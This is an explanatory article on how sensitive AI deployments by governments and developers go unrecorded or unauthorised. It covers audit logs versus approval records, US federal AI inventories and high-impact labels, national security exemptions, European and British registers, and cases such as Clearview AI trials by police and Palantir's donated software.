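# Unrecorded authorisation of sensitive AI deployments by developers and governments

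## What an authorisation record is and why one may be missing

An authorisation record is a lasting record of who approved the use of a system, when, on what legal basis and within what limits. Public bodies and companies keep such records for many activities, from building works to wiretaps. In artificial intelligence (AI), they matter most for sensitive deployments. These are uses in which error or abuse could kill people, coerce them, expose them to spying or shift political power, or in which the system is itself dangerous. Examples include a face-recognition camera at a port, software that proposes targets to an air force, and a model with advanced hacking ability that its developer runs only inside the company. Such deployments sometimes begin with no authorisation record, or with one that omits facts an investigator would later need.

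Authorisation is a decision, by someone with the power to make it, that others may use a system for a stated purpose. A manager who knows about a use and keeps quiet has not authorised it. Neither has an engineer who switches the system on without the power to decide whether it should run.

A system log automatically records what a system did, such as the query, the time, the account and the output, but it need not show who approved the use. Zhao (2026) illustrates this gap with a hypothetical case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm claims that a person approves every email that its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) sends to outsiders. The agent emails an attachment to a press address after a click on "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log records the click and the mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of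 a permission for that email. According to Zhao, the click establishes only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account.

Janssen (2026) generalises this argument in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. To find that delegated authority was valid when it was used, one must know that someone had granted it, that nobody had revoked it, that it covered the action and that it had not expired. A bare log of actions and times contains none of this, even if the software marked each action as "permitted", so one cannot establish from the log alone that the authority was valid. Janssen sets out a plan to test the claim on panels of experts and gives no results yet, though the logical point hardly depends on them.

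### What a complete record holds

The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) provide a model for recording authorisation. They govern a trial at UK ports in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist of people under deportation orders. Before each deployment, an authorising officer must state in writing its aim, the legal powers behind it, why it is necessary "and not just desirable", and why the intrusion is proportionate. The officer also sets the date, time, place and duration. Each written authority lasts at most three days, after which the officer needs a new one. A director should be told of the plan seven days ahead and can veto the deployment but does not authorise it. A careless record would blur this distinction. A central register lists the authorising officer's name and rank, and the camera operator keeps a separate log of alerts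 and how officers responded.

Generalised to other AI systems, a complete record holds:

- the approver's name and office, and the source of that person's authority, such as a statute or a delegation from a superior;
- the system and its version;
- the purpose;
- the limits, including the places and people covered and any human check that must come before action;
- the legal basis;
- the date of approval and the date on which it expires.

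Neither the Home Office's list of contents nor the list in the College of Policing's *Terminology*, which sets common definitions for police forces in England and Wales, includes the system's version. The omission may do little harm for a face-matching tool with a three-day limit. It matters more for a language model that its supplier updates while customers are using it, because the approver may have seen tests of one model while users are running its successor. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes to address this by recording a model's technical history alongside its approvals, waivers (formal permissions to skip a review) and signed attestations in a single chronological ledger. The ledger would be tamper-evident, so a reader could detect later changes to it.

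### Acquiring, fielding and using a system

A sensitive deployment usually involves three decisions, and each needs its own record. An organisation decides to acquire a system, and then to put it into service for some purpose. Someone then decides to use it in a particular case, such as to stop a traveller or watch a household. Different people often approve these decisions, and they look at different facts. A purchasing officer compares suppliers and prices and knows nothing about the household, so that officer's signature is not evidence that anyone approved watching it.

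The Home Office procedures separate the decision to deploy a system from the decision to act on its alerts. The written authority covers the deployment as a whole, but an alert does not by itself justify stopping anyone, and the officer at the scene must make a new decision each time.

The agency that uses a system may also not be the one that bought it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to run face-recognition searches on people its agents encounter. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* reports that ICE says it is not a direct customer of the supplier, NEC, and merely benefits from a contract that another agency, Customs and Border Protection, already had. FedScoop found in January 2026 that a public inventory listed the app as deployed and high-impact while ICE was still working on its AI impact assessment. Neither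 report rules out that someone at ICE approved the app. But the other agency's contract is no substitute for ICE's own decision to deploy it, and the unfinished assessment suggests that whoever made that decision did so without one of the main documents it should have been based on.

Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that an agency must be able to reconstruct what changed after approval and who chose to keep relying on the tool. An expiry date on the authorisation helps because someone then has to sign off on continued use.

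### Secret records and missing ones

People outside an organisation cannot distinguish a secret approval from no approval, but the difference matters greatly for accountability. A judge or an inspector with the right clearance can demand a classified document, and a historian may read it decades later. Neither is possible if the document was never written. There are four possible conditions, depending on what the public can see and what the organisation holds.

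Some deployments have both a public and an internal record. The Home Office trial aims for this, with the department keeping the written authority internal but undertaking to give notice of deployments on its website and publish information about them. Other deployments have only an internal record, as when a named official approves a classified operation on paper. The public learns nothing about the operation, but people with access to the record can still oversee it.

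A public record with no decision behind it is easier to overlook, because outsiders take an organisation's published policy as proof that someone considered the particular use. The app Mobile Fortify is close to an example, though an imperfect one, since some internal document did exist. Biometric Update reported in December 2025 that the published policy of the app's parent department suggests mobile apps that collect biometric data will get a full privacy impact assessment. For this app, the department treated a preliminary document, a privacy threshold analysis, as enough.

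Last, there may be no record at all, public or internal. People may have been too rushed to make one, or they may have deliberately avoided it to give a leader plausible deniability, which is the ability to deny having approved an action because nothing proves the approval. In a US federal agency, failing to document a decision is ordinarily a breach of duty, whatever the motive. The U.S. Code's *Records management by agency heads; general duties* requires the head of each agency to make and preserve adequate documentation of its decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What records are required to provide for adequate documentation of agency business?* extends this to substantive decisions that officials reach orally. Neither text covers private developers.

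A missing record shows that no approval was given only if the register that should contain it is complete for the period. In another part of Zhao's constructed case, an email has no permission on file, but the permission log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The correct verdict is "undecidable", because somebody may have approved the email and the record of it may have been lost with the log. An auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

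### How records fail

The simplest reason a record may be missing is that nobody made one. A team tries a tool, finds it useful and keeps it, without anyone ever deciding whether to authorise it. In other cases, someone does decide but gives the approval orally. Witnesses may remember the approval but disagree about its limits, and some will have reasons to remember it in their own favour.

In other failures, a document does exist. A blanket approval is one decision that permits a whole class of later actions. It is signed and may be lawful, but nothing in it shows that the signatory considered the case that went wrong. The three-day rule at UK ports guards against this by limiting how much one signature can cover.

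A record may also be split among several organisations, each holding enough to account for its own part but not for the outcome. The remedy predates present AI systems. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Compiling a Decision File and an Administrative Record* requires the file that goes to a court to document the decisions of contractors as well as employees, and the involvement of outside parties. When an agency uses an AI supplier, the contract determines whether the agency keeps access to meaningful logs and notices of change, as Sidney points out in Nextgov.

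Misdescription is perhaps the hardest failure to catch, because the file looks complete. Officials may describe a ranking tool as a translation aid, or a live operation as a trial. Software can also create a misleading record without anyone intending it. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an action that an agent took on a user's behalf in the same way as the user's own actions. People also destroy records, sometimes to hide something and sometimes to follow a retention rule (a rule on how long to keep a record). Deletion can be justified, as when the Home Office procedures require staff to delete the personal data behind an alert within 24 hours to protect travellers' privacy. A reviewer who arrives a week later then depends on the quality of the paperwork.

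### The problem of many hands

Even a full set of records may leave responsibility unclear. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute, in so many ways, to what a modern state does that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson still defended individual responsibility, although writers sometimes use the phrase as if it meant that no one is responsible. He rejected the habits of blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, arguing that both distort what responsibility means.

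*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out a two-part test of personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse someone who arranged to be ignorant or was negligent in not knowing. Nor is it an excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it were, every official involved could use it, and no one would be responsible for a harm that people plainly caused.

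After an alert in the port trial, a police officer reviews the image and refers it to an immigration officer, who reviews it again and sends a description to a colleague. The colleague approaches the traveller and decides what to do. If the wrong person is stopped, each of the three can blame another. Records bear on both parts of Thompson's test. The entry for each step shows who contributed what, and a list of the papers the approver had at the time does much to settle a plea of ignorance, though a signature cannot prove that the signatory understood what they signed.

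Thompson also concedes that the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of the faults of everyone in it. He therefore proposes appointing named overseers in advance to answer for the organisation's structure and for repairing its defects. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine because much of the knowledge comes from friends on the inside. Applied to authorisation records, the proposal would make a named person answerable for whether the records exist.

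### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a defence contractor for "document analysis". The contractor builds the model into a search tool and sells it to an interior ministry, whose purchasing office buys it as a translation service. An intelligence unit in the ministry loads intercepted messages and travel records into the tool and has it rank 4,000 people by their likely links to a banned group. The unit puts the top 60 under surveillance. Officers follow one of them, a pharmacist, for five months before discovering that the tool has confused her with a cousin.

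| Party | Record it should hold | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approval of the sale for intelligence work: approver, model version, permitted purposes, any waiver of its own usage policy | Whether the developer knew of the surveillance and accepted it |
| Contractor | The ministry's request, the developer's terms, every change of model, and who approved the resale | Whether the developer's limits ever reached the ministry, and which model did the ranking |
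| Purchasing office | Decision to acquire: approver, stated purpose, rights of access to logs | Who chose the tool, and what they believed they were buying |
| Head of the unit | Decision to field the tool for ranking people: legal basis, tests, limits, expiry | Whether anyone with authority approved ranking as well as translation |
| Official who authorises surveillance | Decision on the pharmacist: legal power, grounds, weight of the ranking, period | Why officers followed her, and whether a person weighed any other evidence |

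The unit should keep a system log as well, with the queries, the scores and the accounts of the analysts who ran them.

If only the unit head's record is missing, the developer can still produce an approved sale, the purchasing office a valid contract, and the authorising official a signed order for the pharmacist, but nothing shows that anyone decided the ministry could select people for surveillance in this way. If the order for the pharmacist is missing, the log may contain her score and the minute at which an analyst opened her file, but not the reason for following her. If the contractor switched to a newer model in the second month and its record of the change is missing, the unit head cannot tell whether the approval covered the model that confused the two cousins, and the developer cannot tell which of its products to examine.

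The pharmacist needs to see much less than an auditor does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that an affected person should see the action that concerned them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. She can see none of this during the surveillance, because telling her would end it. Until it stops, her protection depends on the five records existing and on someone with clearance who can read them for her.

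## Government AI systems left out of public registers

An outsider looking for a government's AI systems would naturally start with a public register, a published list of the systems an authority uses. The tool that misidentified the pharmacist would probably not be listed, because the main registers leave out most intelligence work. Systems that are listed usually appear without the name of anyone who approved them.

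The United States has the longest experience with such a list. In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets the detailed rules. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), required agencies to update their inventories at least once a year and publish a version of them.

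### How a US system enters the inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the instructions for the latest round. A system can drop out at any of five points:

1. **The agency.** The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file an inventory.
2. **The type of system.** Agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that takes in classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion applies to civilian departments too.
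3. **Research.** Basic and applied research is exempt, unless its purpose is to develop an application for the agency or the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals.
4. **The form of reporting.** Twenty common uses, such as summarising a long report or generating code, go on a shared checklist. Any other use needs its own entry, as does any high-impact one, whether the system is in development, on trial, in service or recently retired.
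5. **Publication.** The agency sends its entries to OMB and posts those it can release. It may withhold an entry, or details of one, on grounds such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, but not to conceal a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment.

OMB reviews what agencies submit. If an agency never reports a tool, there is nothing for OMB to review.

### The "high-impact" label and the missing approver

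The most consequential field in an entry records whether a use is "high-impact". Vought defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. Some purposes are presumed to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official can rebut the presumption in a written note to the agency's chief AI officer.

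A high-impact use must meet minimum practices, including testing, human oversight and an impact assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These duties also apply to the Department of Defense, which is exempt only from the inventory. The department could therefore have to publish a summary of a waiver for a system that is not on any public list.

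The impact assessment is the closest thing in this scheme to an authorisation record. It must state the system's purpose and include comments from a reviewer who did not work on it. The person accepting the risk must sign the assessment and receive the reviewer's comments. Under Thompson's test of responsibility, an official who signed after receiving the reviewer's objections would find it hard to plead ignorance.

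Public entries do not show who approved an AI use, because OMB's list of 32 possible fields has none for the approving official. One field gives a contact address, which an agency can replace with a general inbox in the public version. Another records whether the impact assessment is complete, but not who signed it. The "authorization to operate" field concerns the security of the underlying information system, which Vought treats as separate from accepting the risks of an AI use. OMB also counts a use as operational if it is "actively authorized or utilized", so an entry does not establish that anyone approved the system.

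M-25-21 does not require an impact assessment for a use that the agency considers below the high-impact threshold, so nobody has to sign one. Disputes over how a use is labelled are therefore partly about whether anyone must put their name to the decision.

### Counts, omissions and inconsistent labels

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in the latest inventory, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%. The 69% rise is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 in FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 1,757 figure may come from an earlier edition of the 2024 inventory, since the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* includes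 a version dated 16 December 2024. The difference in agency counts is harder to explain.

Some of the growth in disclosed government AI use is only better reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It had started to include research projects. Entries from the rest of the government still rose by about 1,000, but hundreds of NASA's uses could be missing from the register one year and appear the next because of how officials read the instructions.

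According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although in 2021 it had deployed a machine-learning tool, since discontinued, against fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it also had an internal list of 21 AI uses, which it gave to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Officials told GAO that, as of March 2025, all 21 had been retired, paused or never deployed. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO had recommended that 15 of them correct their inventories.

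Brookings also notes that the inventory does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation the Trump administration set up in 2025. There may be few other records of an unlisted use, because under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an agency's use of an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

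Even when agencies report an AI use, its risk label can change. Brookings counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total, compared with 16.5% in the Biden administration's equivalent category in 2024. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their high-risk label and eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The test had changed, so the downgrades do not prove evasion. The old rule covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new one covers only AI that is a principal basis for it. Agencies relied on that narrower wording for more than half of the downgrades.

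Agencies apply the wording differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses as not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. Two offices in the Department of Justice disagreed about what appears to be a single tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials have used it in deciding who is eligible for early release. One office called it high-impact and the other did not.

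Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but found not to be, FedScoop reports. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the outlet that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. It is easier to establish whether the system played any part. The "principal basis" test is narrower, which also helps agencies that want to avoid the paperwork. Several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, adding detail to some entries and removing the high-impact label from others.

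In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This advice is compatible with M-25-21's presumption about screening if a person really makes the decision. But an agency that follows it can use AI to help judge applicants without anyone signing an impact assessment.

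Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. A blank field may only mean that someone failed to copy a finished assessment into the spreadsheet. The figure also includes more worrying entries, in which the agency marked a safeguard as "in process" for a system already in service.

### National security systems after NSPM-11

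President Biden issued separate rules in October 2024 for much of what the inventory excludes. According to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the order, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), applied primarily to the government and not to private companies. An accompanying framework told agencies to catalogue their high-impact national security uses each year, including any operating under a waiver, and report the list to the president's national security adviser. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its purpose, likely benefits, data and risks. The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard but had to justify the waiver in writing.

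This was meant to give inspectors with the right clearance, not the public, a list of sensitive systems with a risk assessment for each.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new order forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for compliance "at every level of command". Its public text does not require agencies to catalogue their uses of AI or assess the risks of each one. It gave officials 90 days to issue a governance policy that includes reporting requirements and is consistent with M-25-21 as far as appropriate. A classified annex and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons were due in the same period.

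The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials issued the governance policy or the annex. A classified annex could exist without public notice, so the lack of news is little evidence that it wasn't issued. The governance policy matters more here because it could bring back a catalogue and something like M-25-21's signed assessments. If officials have not issued it, agencies may still be keeping lists under their own rules, but NSPM-11 itself does not require them to.

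The order does require written reports on one subject, suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, for instance by keeping the power to disable a system that the military depends on. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, but its head must report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate this. The order does not require a responsible official, an expiry date or a written record for a decision to use that supplier's model to select people for surveillance.

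Opinions of the change differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes NSM-25 as outdated and blames it for burdening AI adoption and leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new order pays only lip service to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he notes that experts in both parties have long wanted human commanders to be accountable for military AI, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

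Horowitz is right about the principle, but losing the catalogue does affect how well approval can be traced. A rule that commanders are accountable identifies someone to blame by rank, but it does not show who decided to use a system or what they knew about it. Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top applies here, and the practical remedy is to record this information when the decision is made.

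### European and British registers

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. If an intelligence agency and an ordinary police force both use a system, the Act still covers the police use.

The Act sets up an EU database for the high-risk systems it does cover and requires public authorities to register their use of them. Once these rules apply, an authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it. OMB's guidance sets no such penalty for a missing entry, which may help explain why the SBA went so long without publishing one.

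Police, migration and border uses go into a restricted section of the database, open only to the European Commission and designated national supervisors. Entries there also contain less information. A police force, unlike an ordinary public authority, does not have to include a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Entries in both sections name the person who submitted the information, who may be a clerk with no part in the decision. The restricted section still has an advantage over the American exclusions, because someone outside the police force can check whether a system is listed.

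The United Kingdom uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments can withhold all or part of a record on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, including national security. Compliance was slow at first, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the public site held only 33 records in January 2025.

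The British template has a field for the "senior responsible owner", which departments usually fill with a job title. American and European entries include less than this. The owner of a tool may not be the person who approved it, and people change posts, but an investigator can work out whom to ask from a job title and a date.

### Secrecy on top of opacity

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why the exempt systems are also the hardest to oversee. National security work is one black box, because the public cannot see what agencies do. Democracies therefore rely on substitutes for public scrutiny, such as legislative committees, courts, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers. These overseers have the clearance to ask officials what they did and why.

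Many AI systems produce outputs that even their operators cannot fully explain, which makes a secret agency that uses them harder to oversee. An inspector who asks why analysts watched a particular person may learn only that a model ranked the person highly, and the analysts may know no more than that. In ordinary government, people harmed by a bad model can complain, and journalists and academics can look for a pattern of errors. Secrecy removes most of these outside checks.

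Governments still have good reasons to keep entries on sensitive AI systems from the public. An adversary who knows which model an agency uses can study it for weaknesses, feed it misleading data or learn to avoid the behaviour it flags. Even a bare list of purposes could reveal which problems an agency has solved, and publishing the names of approving officials could put them at risk. These reasons are much weaker when applied to cleared legislators, and they do not justify having no entry at all.

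One compromise is a classified register open to the legislature's intelligence and defence committees. Each entry would list the system, its purpose and limits, who approved it and any waiver. This would partly open the first of Deeks's boxes, since legislators could learn that a system exists and summon the person who approved it. They could not discuss it in public, though, and a committee with few technical staff might learn little from a long list. The register would also depend on agencies to report their systems fully, and the SBA's experience suggests that a register can be incomplete even without secrecy.

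A register would do less about the opacity of the models. An entry can't explain why a model gave the pharmacist a high score, but it could record what tests the approver saw, how often the system made mistakes and what an independent evaluator thought of it. Legislators could then judge whether it was reasonable to rely on the system, even if nobody could explain a particular output. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency who writes alongside Horowitz, wants Congress to put NSPM-11's accountability mechanisms into law and to fund independent evaluation. A statute would also last longer than a memorandum. Another president revoked NSM-25's catalogue after less than two years.

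National security agencies could publish the number of entries in a classified register and the number without a named approver. An adversary would learn very little from these numbers. When an agency withholds high-impact uses from its inventory, OMB already requires it to publish how many of them have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each.

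## Trials, donated tools and subcontracts that bypass formal approval

A register can list only the systems that officials know about, and they often first hear of a system when someone asks to buy it. An official with a budget usually has to approve the spending. Lawyers then read the contract, security staff check the supplier, and an auditor may ask years later what the money was for. For much ordinary software, the purchase is the only step that requires a named person to approve the tool. A tool that is free, or that comes inside a product the agency already pays for, can reach its users without any of these checks.

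Australian Federal Police (AFP) officers tried out face-recognition software without a privacy impact assessment because the trial was free. The AFP told the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), that its purchasing process would have required a full assessment if it had decided to buy the software, according to OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into the Australian Federal Police* (2021). The regulator ruled that the law required an assessment whether or not the force bought the software.

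### Free trials of Clearview AI

The software came from Clearview AI, a US company that had copied more than three billion images from websites. A user uploads a photograph of a face, and the software returns likely matches with links to the pages they came from. Clearview gave free 30-day trials to individual police officers, sometimes without their managers' knowledge. Reason (2021) reports that in 2020 the company began requiring applicants to state that a supervisor had authorised the request. This statement is weak evidence of approval because it comes from the person who wants the tool.

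In February 2020, Clearview admitted that an intruder had accessed its customer list. Around the same time, BuzzFeed News obtained internal company documents showing that people at 2,228 police forces, public bodies and companies had run nearly 500,000 searches. Most of these organisations were on free trials. Clearview's lawyer said the information contained numerous inaccuracies but declined to comment further. Several organisations denied using the tool, then found accounts when they questioned their staff. According to Techdirt's *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches*, the same thing happened at 69 organisations in a later round of BuzzFeed's reporting.

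New York's police department ran more searches than any other organisation on the list, over 11,000 from more than 30 officers' accounts, without a contract. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the department's practices neither authorised such services nor specifically prohibited them. An officer could therefore run thousands of searches without breaking a rule and without anyone having decided whether to allow them. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, had paid for Clearview, but dropped it and banned its use when the company would not fully comply with an audit. Some officers kept using it after the ban and signed up for free trials.

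### What police leaders knew

On 29 January 2020, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the country's privacy regulator, asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, whether it was using Clearview. The RCMP said it was not, but it had bought two licences in October 2019, and its officers had also opened 17 trial accounts. The regulator's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) reports the RCMP's explanation that its privacy staff had asked the force's technical experts, none of whom knew. The RCMP corrected its answer only after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list.

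The RCMP then told the regulator that it had used Clearview 78 times: 19 times to identify victims, 14 to look for suspects on the run and 45 for testing. Clearview's own records showed 521 searches from RCMP accounts. The RCMP replied that one "use" could include several searches, for example of the same child at different ages. An average of fewer than seven searches per use could explain the gap, but the RCMP could not prove this because it had not tracked searches outside investigations. The regulator concluded that the RCMP had failed to account for about 85% of the searches, and could not say with confidence that officers had made them for professional purposes.

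Neither the two paid licences nor the trials triggered a privacy assessment, which shows that a purchase does not guarantee scrutiny. The RCMP let officers try new techniques with local approval and left supervisors to decide whether an assessment was necessary. It completed the checklist for deciding whether it needed an assessment only in June 2020, eight months after the first searches. It had already tightened its rules that March, allowing divisions to use face recognition only in emergencies, such as an imminent threat to life, and requiring a senior officer to approve each request.

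The regulator found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information that Clearview had collected unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that it had no duty to check that a supplier complied with privacy law and lacked the expertise to do so. It still accepted the regulator's recommendations, and RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) calls them an important step forward. The RCMP also set up a unit to vet new investigative technology.

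Ten members of the Australian Federal Police's centre against child exploitation registered for trials from November 2019, and seven ran searches. No one outside the centre's command knew. The New Daily (2020) reports emails in which an officer asks whether information-security staff had raised any concerns. A colleague replies that the team had not yet consulted them and was running the app on a personal phone.

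On 21 January 2020 an AFP spokesperson reportedly told the media that the force did not use Clearview. Staff at the centre knew otherwise, and later that day its coordinator of operations emailed to ask who had approved the software, which an authorisation record would have shown. The force also refused three freedom-of-information requests because it failed to find the centre's documents. It later said it had denied using the tool because the trial was not visible outside the centre's command, according to iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI*.

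The AFP argued that the officers had broken no internal rule, because its guidelines did not mention free trials, and that the trial was limited. The OAIC found no evidence that anyone had taken steps to limit its scope or length. Officers had searched for victims and suspects in active investigations. A government contract would have had to bind Clearview to Australian privacy rules, but there was no contract because the AFP had not bought the tool.

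New Zealand's police approved their trial, which ran between February and March 2020, at a lower level than their leaders expected. A review overseen by the country's police watchdog, the Independent Police Conduct Authority, found that an internal governance group had approved the trial but the police executive had not (IPCA, 2020). The Police Commissioner, Andrew Coster, told the Privacy Commissioner that he had not known about it, according to RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020). RNZ, the public broadcaster, uncovered the trial through an information request, not the leaked list.

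How serious this failure was depends on whose approval the police needed. RNZ (2020) reported that the trial lacked the necessary sign-offs from the Police Commissioner, the Privacy Commissioner and the Cabinet. But *On facial recognition, police, and regulation of new technologies*, from the New Zealand research centre Koi Tū, points out that the police had no formal duty to consult the Privacy Commissioner, though it would have been good practice. An internal paper by Dalziel, a detective in the high-tech crime group, also records a meeting of legal, privacy and technical experts on 14 February, so some people had evidently considered the risks. But the police seem to have lacked a clear rule about who could approve a trial.

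In the trial, officers ran about 150 searches of police volunteers and 30 for about five suspects, and found one match, for someone whose photo had already been in the media. Their manager conceded that they should have sought approval first, according to RNZ's *Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech* (2020).

The police have since adopted such a rule. Under a policy current in July 2024, New Zealand Police staff must get formal approval from a security and privacy group, with the endorsement of a second governance group, before they run any trial or switch on an extra function in technology they already have. Covering extra functions is useful for AI tools because a supplier can add face matching to an approved camera system through a software update.

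Australia's experience suggests that new rules are not enough if managers cannot see what staff are doing online. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI* reports that the AFP restricted such trials after the Clearview affair. The force later discovered, while answering another information request, that staff had visited two other face-search websites. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools* reports that three of the 41 users may have used the sites for operational work. Clearview was also used on AFP case material without anyone at the force needing an account. In 2024 the AFP confirmed that it had given the material to a foreign police partner, which analysed it with Clearview, according to IAPP's *Investigation finds Clearview AI still used by Australian police* (2024).

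### Donated and private systems in New Orleans

Donated software can stay in use much longer than a 30-day trial. From 2012 the US data-analysis company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its software for free. The software linked people through police records, social media and other data to identify those likely to commit or suffer violence. Ali Winston revealed the programme in The Verge in February 2018 and found that key city council members had never heard of it. The city did not renew the agreement that year.

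Mayor Mitch Landrieu had signed an agreement with Palantir, so this approval left a record that let an investigator trace the decision to him. But the agreement was part of the mayor's philanthropic campaign against murder and never went through public procurement. The council therefore had no spending request to question, and probably no other occasion to examine the software.

More recently, police in New Orleans received face recognition alerts from a system they neither bought nor ran. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, operates a network of cameras in the city, some of which compare passing faces with a watchlist. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA's software had been sending alerts to officers' phones for about two years. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to look for specific suspects in serious crimes, and required trained examiners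 to check the matches and the department to report its use to the council. The alerts bypassed these steps. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended them in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the law.

No one in the New Orleans police had to decide to deploy Project NOLA's cameras. A private organisation chose the place and period, and a police officer needed only to receive an alert and act on it. In the UK port trial, by contrast, an authorising officer must set both in writing. Supporters of Project NOLA could point to dozens of arrests, and New Orleans is short of police officers, so it has obvious reasons to accept free help. A rule requiring written approval before officers act on any outside face-recognition alert, whoever owns the camera, would close the gap in authorisation.

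### How Claude reached the US armed forces

Subcontracts do involve a signed purchase, but the signature may cover one company's product that contains another company's AI model. In November 2024 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its language model, Claude, would be available to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud servers. Claude became the first commercial language model authorised for use on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The Pentagon also signed a direct agreement with Anthropic in 2025.

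On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Claude's role is less certain. Breaking Defense refers to the reported use of Claude to plan combat operations, while Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says only that it was reportedly involved. Planning a raid would call for different limits in an authorisation record than summarising documents for its planners. Neither account names an official who approved either use.

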